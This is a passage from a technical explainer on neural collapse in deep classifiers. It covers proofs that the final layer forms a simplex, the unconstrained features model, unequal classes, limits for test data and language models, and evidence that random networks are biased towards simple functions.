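The pseudoinverse of a matrix is its transpose with each nonzero singular value s replaced by 1/s. This generally changes the shape of the arrangement, because it rescales different directions by different amounts. For a simplex ETF, however, all C − 1 nonzero singular values are equal, so the pseudoinverse is the transpose divided by s². Therefore W = Ṁᵀ/s², and the weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means, which is NC3.

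The score of class c is now (μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G)/s² + 1/C. The squared distance from h to the class mean is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and under NC2 the last term is too. Only the middle term differs, and it is smallest for the class with the highest score, so the two rules always agree, which is NC4. If the class means had different lengths, the last term would vary and the rules could disagree.

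If the class means are the four corners of the tetrahedron, for example, then μ_G = 0 and s² = 4, the weight vectors are the corners divided by 4, and each offset is 1/4. A training image of the first class, at (1, 1, 1), scores 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 for its own class and −1/4 + 1/4 = 0 for the others, which are exactly the targets used with squared loss. Suppose the network maps a new image to (1, 0.2, −0.4).

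| Class mean | Score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | −0.15 | 7.4 |

Both rules pick the second class, and they rank all four classes in the same order.

The 480 networks, however, were trained with cross-entropy loss, for which Papyan and colleagues relied on the multi-class theorem by Soudry and colleagues. In that theorem, the maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that keep the correct class's score at least 1 above every other class's.

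Under NC1, each class has only one distinct feature vector, its mean. Write m_c for μ_c − μ_G and, as the proof does, measure features from the global mean. The conditions become (w_c − w_c′)·m_c ≥ 1 for every pair of different classes. Adding up all C(C − 1) of them, and using the fact that the m_c sum to zero, leaves one combined condition,

w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ + … + w_C·m_C ≥ C − 1.

The shortest set of weights that meets this single condition has each w_c proportional to its m_c, because any component in another direction adds length without helping to meet the condition. In a simplex ETF, these weights make the correct class outscore every other class by exactly 1, so they also meet the original conditions. Since the single condition is weaker than the original ones, no shorter weights could meet those, so these weights solve the original problem and NC3 holds. NC4 follows by the same comparison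 of distances as before. In the tetrahedron example, the maximum-margin weights are again the corners divided by 4.

Because of these proofs, a theory does not have to explain NC3 and NC4 separately. Measuring them is still useful because neither theorem applies exactly to networks that train for 350 epochs with weight decay while their features keep changing. Convergence to the maximum margin can be extremely slow, so the theorem by Soudry and colleagues does not guarantee that the weights line up with the means within an ordinary training run. The squared-loss proof became more relevant to practice when Han and colleagues trained networks with squared loss and observed all four properties on five of the seven datasets.

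### How much the symmetry determines

The maximum-margin theorem takes the features as given, whereas neural collapse also restricts the features. Papyan and colleagues describe the resulting classifiers as a "very tiny subset" of those the theorem allows.

With ten classes, the vectors have ten lengths and 45 pairwise angles, and NC2 fixes all 55 numbers except for one common scale. With 1,000 classes, it fixes all but one of 500,500 numbers. The geometry is therefore almost completely predictable before training starts, and in this sense the classical expectation about the final layer was badly wrong.

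With ten classes and 512 features, the last layer has 5,120 weights, leaving out the offsets. Fifty-five numbers describe the lengths of the ten class weight vectors and the angles between them, and the remaining 5,065 describe how the arrangement is turned within the 512-dimensional space. NC1 to NC4 do not constrain this rotation. They also do not determine which class is at which corner of the simplex, because a rotation or reflection can exchange any two corners.

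The symmetry helped to explain earlier measurements of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a trained network. In networks with C classes, researchers had found about C eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Earlier work had traced these large eigenvalues to the class means and the many small ones to variation within classes. Papyan and colleagues point out that the large eigenvalues stand out only if the class means are long compared with the variation within classes, a condition that NC1 produces.

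### Accuracy after zero training error

Papyan and colleagues reported that networks also improved during the terminal phase. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the epoch when the training error reached zero and then at the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
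| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairs, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50. Most of the mean comes from VGG and DenseNet on STL-10, and VGG on ImageNet, which each gained nearly 3 points. Without those three, the average change is about 0.1 points. Some of the rises are tiny, such as the ResNet's gain of 0.02 points on CIFAR-100, which is two images in a test set of 10,000.

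Accuracy fell for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both the ResNet and the DenseNet on ImageNet, where the DenseNet lost 2.66 points. These exceptions all occurred on the two datasets with the most classes, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The way the networks were chosen also favours a rise in test accuracy after zero error. Papyan and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy at the last epoch, not at the epoch of zero error. If accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, this tends to pick runs whose last epoch happened to be good. A network that reached zero error before one of the tenfold cuts in the learning rate may also have improved because of that cut. The results show that training far past zero error usually did no harm on these datasets, with ImageNet as the main exception, but they do not show that neural collapse caused the gains.

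### Resistance to small changes in the image

To measure robustness, Papyan and colleagues sampled 100 test images for each pair and used DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. They divided the size of that change by the size of the image and averaged over the 100 images. A value of 0.02 means that changing an image by 2% of its size was typically enough to alter the prediction.

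Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this measure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the pairs. The mean is nearly ten times the median, so a few pairs must have improved far more than the rest. Most of the total improvement in robustness came during the terminal phase.

The geometry should bring some benefit because the nonzero singular values of the matrix of class means in a simplex ETF are all equal. None is small enough to amplify noise in one direction far more than in another, as small singular values can in least squares. Papyan and colleagues also proved that a simplex ETF is the best arrangement of class means for a linear classifier whose features carry slight Gaussian noise.

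But these arguments concern changes to the features, and DeepFool changes the image. The layers before the last can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features, and neural collapse does not limit how large. The study also did not include networks that trained equally long without collapsing, so another effect of longer training could have caused the robustness. DeepFool also may not find the smallest change that alters the network's prediction, so some of the measured rise in robustness could reflect a less successful search.

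### The same geometry with different predictions

Papyan and colleagues suggested that the benefits of interpolation in overparameterised networks are "directly related" to neural collapse, but their accuracy figures show that much else must matter too. On CIFAR-100, the final layers of all three networks moved towards the same arrangement of 100 points, yet at the last epoch the DenseNet classified 76.56% of the test images correctly and the VGG network only 63.85%. The two networks must therefore label at least 12.7% of the test images differently. On ImageNet, the ResNet and the VGG network must differ on at least 14.3% of the test images.

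This is possible because NC1 to NC3 describe only the features of training images and the weights of the last layer, not where the earlier layers map a new image. NC4 applies to new images, but it covers only the final step, in which the network picks the class mean nearest to the image's features. For the same reason, a network can confuse cats with dogs more often than with ships, even if all the class means are equally far apart.

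Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that one can construct a model that collapses perfectly on its training data and labels new inputs at random. Collapse is not necessary for good predictions either, since networks that see each example at most once can predict as well as networks that interpolate, without collapsing on their training data. Whether the features of test images also draw together is therefore a separate question. AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) reports that the original researchers saw this happen, but much more slowly than for training images, whereas Hui and colleagues found that the test features still varied substantially in every setting they tried.

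## Why the final layer becomes symmetric, and where it does not

Three families of network moved towards the same final-layer geometry on seven datasets, so the cause is probably not specific to one architecture or one set of images. Most theories of neural collapse drastically simplify the network by assuming that the layers before the last can map each training image to any vector. Researchers then work out which vectors would be best.

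### Features as free variables

The unconstrained features model leaves out the images and every layer except the last. Each training example has its own feature vector, and training adjusts these vectors directly, along with the weights W and offsets b of the final classifier. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) analysed an early version with squared loss. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, moved closer to ordinary training by using cross-entropy and weight decay. With C classes, n examples in each and N = Cn examples in total, they minimise

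(1/N) Σ CE(W h + b, c) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

The sum runs over all examples, h is the example's feature vector, c is its class, and CE is the cross-entropy of the resulting scores. ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature vectors, and the three λs set the strengths of the penalties.

Real training penalises the weights of the earlier layers, not the features. But small weights in those layers keep the features small, as long as the inputs are bounded. Zhu and colleagues compared the two penalties by training 18-layer ResNets with the penalty on the features instead. Test accuracy was 99.57% on MNIST and 77.92% on CIFAR-10, against 99.60% and 78.42% with ordinary weight decay, and the networks collapsed in much the same way.

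NC1, the collapse of each class to a single point, has a short proof in this model. Hold W and b fixed and look at one example of class c. Its feature vector h appears only in

(1/N) CE(W h + b, c) + (λ_H/2)‖h‖².

Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The scores are linear in h, so the first term is convex in h. The second term is strictly convex, meaning that its graph lies strictly below that line between the two points. The sum is therefore strictly convex and has exactly one minimum. The sum depends on the example's class but not on which member of the class it is, so the same h minimises it for every example in the class, and all their features coincide at the optimum.

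The argument needs the feature penalty, because without it two features could differ along a direction that W ignores and still have the same loss. The classes don't have to be the same size. The argument also holds at every point where the gradient of the whole loss is zero, because a strictly convex function of h can have zero gradient only at its minimum.

### Why equal classes form a simplex

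We now have one vector h_c per class and need to know where these vectors lie. Zhu and colleagues answer this by finding a lower bound on the loss and the conditions for reaching it. The shorter version below leaves out the offsets, which turn out to be equal for all classes.

A lead is the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score. The cross-entropy of an example is log(1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum runs over the C − 1 wrong classes. This function is convex in the leads, so for a given average lead m, the average loss is lowest when all leads are equal, and its value is then log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−m)).

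A large lead requires long vectors, which the penalties make expensive. If w̄ is the average of the weight vectors, then

(C − 1)m = Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·h_c.

For any positive number a, the product w·h is at most ½(a‖w‖² + ‖h‖²/a), with equality only when h = a w. Choosing a = √(λ_W/(nλ_H)) shows that the penalties on W and H add up to at least √(nλ_Wλ_H)(C − 1)m. They equal this bound only if the weight vectors average to zero and h_c = a w_c for every class. The second condition is NC3, the alignment of the classifier with the class means.

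Only a simplex ETF meets all these conditions. Since every lead equals m, a(‖w_c‖² − w_c·w_c′) = m for every pair of classes. Swapping c and c′ changes only the squared length, so all the weight vectors have the same length. The dot products between different vectors are then equal too. Vectors with equal lengths and equal pairwise angles that sum to zero form a simplex ETF.

Only the scale remains to be determined, and the best lead m minimises log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−m)) + √(nλ_Wλ_H)(C − 1)m. Zhu and colleagues used λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001 in their ResNet check. For ten classes of 5,000 examples each, these values give a lead of about 3.6, which gives the correct class a probability of 80%. Weaker penalties give longer vectors in the same arrangement. If the penalties are so strong that C√(nλ_Wλ_H) is at least 1, the best solution sets every vector to zero.

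In most image classifiers, the last-layer features come out of a ReLU, so they can't be negative and their class means can't form a simplex centred on zero. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues solved the model under this restriction in *Memorization-Dilation* (2022). When the penalties are weak enough, the class means have equal lengths and are perpendicular to each other. Subtracting their average from each one recovers the simplex. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the corners of an equilateral triangle around their mean.

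### No bad local minima

Gradient descent may not find the best solution, even though that solution has such a simple form. W multiplies the features in the loss, so the problem is convex in the features alone but not in W and the features together. Zhu and colleagues proved that the problem is still benign if the classes are equal in size and the features have more dimensions than there are classes. Every point with zero gradient is then either a simplex solution or a strict saddle, a point from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

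The extra dimension guarantees a direction in feature space that the classifier does not use, and this direction provides the way out of a saddle. Adding small components along it to both the weights and the features changes the scores by the product of those components, so the gain in fit and the added penalty both grow with the square of the step size. At a saddle, the gain can exceed the added penalty. Earlier theorems about strict saddles then imply that gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches a simplex solution.

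On this account, neural collapse is a property of the loss rather than of a particular optimiser. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS, a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss. All three led to collapse, but test accuracy differed notably between them. In another experiment, they fixed the final classifier as a simplex ETF before training, and accuracy did not fall.

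### Collapse on random and noisy labels

These proofs do not use the images, and they use the labels only to sort the examples into groups, so they hold even if the groups are meaningless. If we give each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images a random label, each class gets about 5,000 images, with a standard deviation of 67, so the classes stay nearly equal in size. The model therefore predicts an almost perfect simplex even for labels that carry no information, provided that the network is large enough for its features to behave like free variables.

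Zhu and colleagues tested this prediction with ResNets and four-layer fully connected networks of various widths. Sufficiently wide networks fitted all the random labels and collapsed. Narrower ones made more training errors and collapsed less. Although the wide networks fitted only noise and can't predict the random label of a new image better than chance, their final layers approach the same geometry as those of useful classifiers.

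Nguyen and colleagues studied the more common case in which only some labels are wrong. They took two classes from each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and redrew each training label at random with a probability between 2.5% and 40%. They trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They measured memorisation as the total distance between the features of the images with redrawn labels and the average feature of test images from the same true class. If a picture of a 1 has the label 0, fitting that label means moving the picture's features away from those of the other 1s.

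They then computed the NC1 ratio on test images and called it dilation. With cross-entropy, its square root rose roughly in proportion to memorisation until memorisation became large. Their explanation is that a mislabelled 1 still looks like other 1s, so a network that learns to map it far from them also maps new 1s less consistently. Fitting the noise therefore affects the positions of new images, while the class centres keep their regular arrangement.

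Label smoothing reduced the damage. With two classes, the version Nguyen and colleagues used replaces the target probabilities 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. At the same noise level, networks trained this way memorised less, but a given amount of memorisation still came with the same dilation as without smoothing. Nguyen and colleagues added the proportionality between memorisation and dilation to the unconstrained features model as an assumption, without explaining it. They also assumed that networks memorise only the wrong labels. They then proved that, for two classes and little noise, smoothing leads to less dilation than plain cross-entropy.

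### From free features to trained networks

A model without inputs can't show that a real network can collapse its training data, or that training will make it do so. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) proves NC1 for a class of deep networks trained end to end by gradient descent, with squared loss and weight decay. These networks end with at least two linear layers with no activation function between them.

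Let V be the second-to-last weight matrix and W the last. Weight decay gradually balances them, meaning that WᵀW approaches VVᵀ. Suppose the balance is exact and the network fits its labels exactly. If z and z′ are the last-layer features of two images in the same class, then Wz = Wz′, so W maps z − z′ to zero. Since z and z′ are both outputs of V, so is their difference. But balance makes every output of V orthogonal to all vectors that W maps to zero, so z − z′ is orthogonal to itself and must be zero. Weight decay on the last two layers thus replaces the artificial penalty on the features. Jacot and colleagues show that approximate fit and balance give approximate collapse.

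Proving that training reaches this state requires several further assumptions. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, which means 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and from the second layer on, no layer may be wider than the one before. The activation function must be smooth with a slope that never falls to zero, which rules out ReLU. The initial weights must satisfy a condition on their size, and the weight decay and step size must be small. Under these assumptions, the network first fits the labels in time that grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Balancing then takes time proportional to 1/λ. Weaker weight decay therefore allows a more exact collapse but makes it slower.

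The regular angles between class means require further conditions. Jacot and colleagues prove that these angles arise in networks near the global optimum, and in networks that fit the data while remaining stable at large learning rates. Both proofs rely on having many linear layers, whereas ordinary classifiers have only one. If balanced linear layers together stretch some directions 16 times as much as others, the ratio for each layer is 4 with two layers and about 1.4 with eight. As layers are added, the last one comes closer to stretching all directions equally, and the class means come closer to being perpendicular. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the class means became more regular with more linear layers.

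Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, used neither weight decay nor extreme width. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on cross-entropy by gradient flow. Their main assumption is that any two inputs have a positive dot product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. Photographs with non-negative pixel values can't satisfy this before centring, but they report that simple real data satisfy it approximately. They also assume very small initial weights, balanced between the two layers, and further conditions on the data and the starting directions.

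While the weights are still tiny, the hidden units change direction much more than length. They turn towards individual classes, so inputs from different classes activate different units, and the features of different classes become perpendicular. Later, the preference for a large margin lines up the units within each class. If all the units for a class have input weights along the same vector u, then the feature of an input x is u·x times a fixed vector. The features of that class therefore share a direction but can differ in length. This is weaker than NC1, although a layer that rescales every feature to the same length would complete the collapse.

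Other work also takes the data into account. According to Jacot and colleagues, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) proved collapse in a model trained layer by layer with kernels. The mechanism they proposed is the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which changes to the input affect the output most. Hong and Ling (2024) gave conditions under which networks with two or three layers can represent the optimum of the unconstrained features model. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024) obtained mostly negative results for wide two-layer networks in the kernel regime, where training hardly changes the features. We should expect this if collapse depends on the features changing.

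*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) also cites a proof that collapse is optimal in ResNets and transformers. This means the optimum is not limited to models without inputs, but the proof does not establish whether training reaches it, or how soon.

### How soon networks collapse

Rupa's own experiments suggest that collapse can take a long time. A fully connected network trained with cross-entropy and Adam classified all its training images correctly from epoch 10, but after 600 epochs its NC1 ratio had not fallen below 0.076, still above her usual criterion for collapse of 0.01. Zero training error is therefore not enough to produce collapse within an ordinary training run. To reach the criterion, she trained networks with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then switched to squared loss. Too much weight decay also prevented collapse. The choice of optimiser may matter more than the experiments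 by Zhu and colleagues suggest, since Rupa cites a proof that AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, does not converge to collapse.

She also found that the average length of the features at collapse was nearly the same across runs with the same architecture and dataset. It varied by less than 8% between runs when the activation function stayed the same. Depth, width and weight decay mainly changed how soon the network reached collapse. When she multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training, their length returned to the same value. The unconstrained features model suggests why weight decay matters so little. Under squared loss, a good fit fixes the product of the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and the penalties fix only their ratio. Strengthening both penalties by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged.

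The networks were small, and most conditions had only three random seeds. The characteristic length has to be measured again for each combination, because switching from the fully connected network to a ResNet raised it by 23% on one dataset and by 458% on another. Rupa describes the length as a landmark of the collapsed state, not as a trigger or an early warning.

### Low-rank solutions that beat collapse

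In deep networks, the class means often become regular in several of the later layers, a pattern called deep neural collapse. Researchers have modelled this by adding further layers to the unconstrained features model, with a penalty on each. Deep collapse is then no longer always the best solution, because some solutions of lower rank, in which the class scores vary along fewer independent directions, have a lower penalised loss. In 2024, Súkeník and colleagues showed this for non-linear layers, and Garrod and Keating showed it for linear ones.

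Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that depth alone favours low rank, even without the penalties. When cross-entropy is trained without any penalty, the weights grow for ever and training selects the solution with the largest margin for a given weight size. Suppose L matrices follow the features, and each of them, like the matrix of features, is scaled to length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each matrix spreads its length equally over the same r directions, it multiplies vectors in those directions by 1/√r, and the product of all L + 1 matrices has length r^(−L/2). For ten classes, a simplex uses nine directions and a regular decagon uses two, so with L = 4 the product has length 1/81 for the simplex and 1/4 for the decagon.

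The simplex still has the wider angles, so we have to compare the smallest lead of a correct score over a wrong one. The table gives this lead for ten classes, relative to the simplex's. The third column is for classes placed at the two ends of five perpendicular axes.

| Matrices after the features | Simplex (9 directions) | Five opposite pairs (5 directions) | Regular decagon (2 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
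| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 12.7 | 150 |

The simplex does better than the opposite pairs with one matrix, but worse with two. Garrod and colleagues proved that deep collapse is not globally optimal with two matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. They also proved that, for unlimited depth, the best arrangement among solutions that satisfy NC1 and certain symmetry conditions places the classes evenly around a circle. The opposite pairs and the circle appear to be softmax codes, the largest-margin solutions for features with too few dimensions to hold a simplex. In their experiments with ten classes, the average rank of the trained solutions fell as depth increased.

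Practical networks nevertheless collapse, possibly because deep collapse is still a local optimum, so training can end there. In the models with penalties, it failed to appear in experiments only when the penalties were strong. The starting point may also contribute. In a product of many matrices, directions that are already strong grow faster, which favours low rank. But a wide random network starts with many directions of similar strength, and Garrod and colleagues proved that this pushes early training towards collapse. All these proofs treat the features as free variables, and those by Garrod and colleagues also assume linear layers, so they may not apply to ordinary deep networks.

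The low-rank solutions also show why a lower training loss need not mean better predictions. They achieve a lower loss by making the scores larger, which raises the network's confidence, but their classes are less well separated in angle. Garrod and colleagues suggest that these solutions may generalise worse than collapsed ones.

### Unequal classes

The simplex depends on classes of equal size. Suppose that two rare classes have k examples each and share the same feature and the same weight vector, so that the classifier can't tell them apart. To separate them, move their weight vectors by ε and their features by δ in opposite directions along an unused axis. For small steps, this lowers the average cross-entropy by 2kεδ/N. The extra penalty is λ_Wε² + kλ_Hδ², which is at least 2εδ√(kλ_Wλ_H). Separating the classes therefore pays only if

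√k/N > √(λ_Wλ_H).

Suppose eight classes have 5,000 images each and two other classes are rare. With the penalties from the ResNet check, the best solution gives the two rare classes the same feature and the same weights if each has fewer than 163 images.

Fang, He, Long and Su studied unequal classes in a closely related model in 2021 and called this effect minority collapse. NC1 still holds, in an extreme form, but the geometry is no longer a simplex and the classifier makes systematic errors on the rare classes, even on the training data. Weaker penalties lower the threshold for collapse. The class sizes and penalties determine the result, so the final layer is predictable even though it classifies the rare classes poorly.

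### Test images and new tasks

Hui and colleagues distinguished two ways collapse might extend to new images. In strong test collapse, training maps every new image to the point of its most probable class, while weak test collapse only requires that each new image map to one of the class points, possibly the wrong one. Both definitions must hold for training sets of any size. Strong collapse is therefore impossible in practice, because it would mean that ten training images are enough to obtain the best possible classifier. Weak collapse is possible in principle, but they measured both and found neither.

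They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images. With more images, the features of test images varied less within each class, but those of training images varied more. This pattern is partly due to when training stopped. Hui and colleagues expect that with unlimited training, the variation on the training set would disappear at every training-set size, while the variation on test images would still depend on the amount of data.

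Collapse can also discard information that a later task needs. Suppose a network trained to separate two groups of five classes each maps every image, including new ones, to one of two points. A classifier that receives only those points cannot tell the five classes in a group apart, so its accuracy on the ten classes is at most 20%. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training a ResNet to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, saving it at different stages and retraining each saved network to recognise eight individual classes. Networks that had collapsed more on their training data were less accurate on the new task. A fully connected network that first learned to separate odd from even digits showed the same pattern. The more collapsed networks had also trained longer, so something else about long training may have contributed.

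Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) had also examined the variation of test features in a study of collapse and transfer learning. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hui and colleagues say that test features collapse only if their variation vanishes as training continues on a training set of fixed size, and they note that the earlier results do not meet this condition. The features of a test class can cluster more tightly as the training set grows without collapsing in this sense, and Hui and colleagues observed this in their own measurements. Nguyen and colleagues likewise treat dilation as a matter of degree, and tighter test classes are easier for a linear classifier to separate.

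### Regression and language models

Regression has no classes, but the argument for NC1 still applies. Suppose that a network predicts q numbers for each input, the targets are y, and we minimise ½‖W h + b − y‖² + (λ/2)‖h‖² for each example. This is strictly convex in h, and its only solution is

h = Wᵀ(WWᵀ + λI)⁻¹(y − b).

Two inputs with the same target therefore have the same feature, and all the features lie in a space of at most q dimensions. If a network predicts a car's speed and steering angle from 512-dimensional features, the features collapse onto a plane. Jacot and colleagues cite work by Andriopoulos and colleagues (2024) that extends neural collapse and the unconstrained features model to regression.

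A language model is formally a classifier, since it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, but it fails several of the conditions for a simplex. Some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. The vocabulary also often has more tokens than the feature vector has dimensions, and Zhu and colleagues point out that C vectors can't form a simplex in too few dimensions. Softmax codes would then be closer to the best arrangement.

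The same context can also have different continuations. After "she opened the", one text continues with "door" and another with "letter". The network computes one feature for that context, so the feature can't lie at the class means of both words, and training can't remove the resulting error. In the unconstrained features model, strict convexity implies that contexts have the same feature if they occur equally often and have the same distribution of next tokens. Any collapse would therefore group contexts by that distribution rather than by the token that followed each one in the training text.

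Large language models usually don't train for many epochs. Hui and colleagues note that training on text collected from the internet often lasts less than one epoch, so the model never returns to an example to fit it exactly. Such a model doesn't reach the terminal phase of training, and the theorems about that phase don't apply to it. Over many epochs, a large model could in principle memorise most long contexts, because they rarely repeat.

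## Whether the bias lies in the architecture or in the training

Neural collapse fixes the geometry of the final layer but not the predictions on new inputs, which depend on the function that the whole network computes. The optimiser may steer training towards functions that predict well, since in simple models gradient descent provably converges to some perfect fits rather than others. But the architecture may already make such functions more likely. If most of the weights that fit the training data also predict well on new inputs, almost any method of finding weights that fit will produce a good classifier.

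This second possibility allows a direct test of the classical expectation that perfect fits are mostly arbitrary on new inputs. We draw all the weights at random, discard them if they misclassify any training example, and repeat until a draw fits, so chance alone decides which perfect fit we get. If the classical expectation were right, the resulting classifier would do no better than guessing. In small experiments it does much better than that, though usually worse than a network trained by gradient descent. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between the two remains with more data.

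### Counting functions and measuring weights

On a fixed list of inputs, the function a classifier computes is the list of labels it gives. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, there are 10^10,000 possible lists, even if the network labels every training image correctly. Nearly all of them are correct for about 10% of the images, so a method that picked uniformly among all the functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance.

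Choosing weights at random makes some functions more likely than others. For example, a single unit with two binary inputs might output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight is −1 or 1, and b is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, the unit has 16 possible settings. There are also 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. Four of the settings always output 0 and another four always output 1. The other eight each give a different function, such as "both inputs are 1", and six functions don't occur at all. A unit with random settings is therefore constant with probability 1/2, compared with 1/8 for a function picked at random from the 16.

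Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this map from parameters to functions in deep networks, in work published in 2019. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, summarise the main finding as an upper limit on the probability P(f) that random weights give the function f:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K(f) measures the complexity of f. Ideally, K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the function's list of outputs. No algorithm can compute that in general, so researchers use a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts how many new patterns appear as one reads through the list. A list of zeros has very low complexity, while a list of coin flips has nearly the highest possible.

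For ReLU networks, this simplicity bias hardly depended on the distribution of the random weights. That made the bias look robust, but Mingard and colleagues point out that if nobody can change the bias, it is hard to show that the good predictions come from it rather than from some other property of the network.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

Mingard and colleagues found that they could change the bias by using tanh units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. They studied functions of seven binary inputs. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers, with 40 units per hidden layer, and was large enough to represent all of them. They drew 100 million sets of Gaussian weights, recorded which function each set produced, and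 repeated this as they increased the weights' standard deviation σ_w from 1 to 8.

At σ_w = 1, the probability that a random network computes a particular function of complexity K falls roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as another. In contrast, nearly all functions picked uniformly at random are complex.

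A small change in the exponent would break the cancellation. If each function's probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the total probability of all functions with complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K). Together, functions with K = 120 would then be 1,024 times as likely as functions with K = 20, even though each simple function would still be far more likely than each complex one.

Larger initial weights have an effect of this kind in tanh networks. When σ_w is large enough, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the average probability is 2^(−128), so each of them has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Random networks at this σ_w are overwhelmingly likely to compute complex functions.

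Mingard and colleagues trained networks on target functions of different complexity, fitting 64 of the 128 inputs without error and testing on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one uniformly at random did no better than chance. For simple targets, networks initialised with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than those initialised with σ_w = 8. From 1,000 random starts, the σ_w = 1 networks most often reached a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically reached more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. The simplicity bias therefore helps only on some problems, and no learner can beat another on average over all 2^128 targets.

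Mingard and colleagues also tested the capacity argument directly by setting an upper limit on complexity and discarding every solution above it. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew linearly with the limit, as the classical theory predicts, while the error of the σ_w = 1 network barely changed. So capacity does cause overfitting in a learner with no inductive bias, but access to more complex functions does little harm to a learner that rarely picks them.

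The initial weights also affect how gradient descent proceeds, which could explain the difference between the two groups without any reference to the prior, the distribution over functions before training. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the outcome of training from the prior alone. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With an error of 10% and 64 examples, for instance, this is about 0.12%. If training behaved like a random draw from all the weights that fit, the probability of ending with complexity K would be roughly proportional to

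P(K)(1 − ε_K)^m,

where P(K) is the prior probability of complexity K and ε_K is the error of the best functions with that complexity. This formula matched the main features of the trained networks' complexities for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. It contains no information about gradient descent, so the match is good evidence that the prior mattered in these small networks.

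The evidence from image data is less direct, because these systems are too large for the calculation that worked for 128 inputs. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also predicted worse when they started with larger weights or had more layers, both of which push tanh networks further into the chaotic regime. Smaller initial weights helped less when 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels were corrupted, just as they had helped less with complex Boolean targets. Whether the bias at initialisation survives training in larger networks is a separate question.

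### Why random guessing can generalise

Guess-and-check draws random weights until the network fits all the training data. It is impractical for training useful networks, but it removes the optimiser from the experiment. It also has a simple guarantee, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces to two papers from 2024, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

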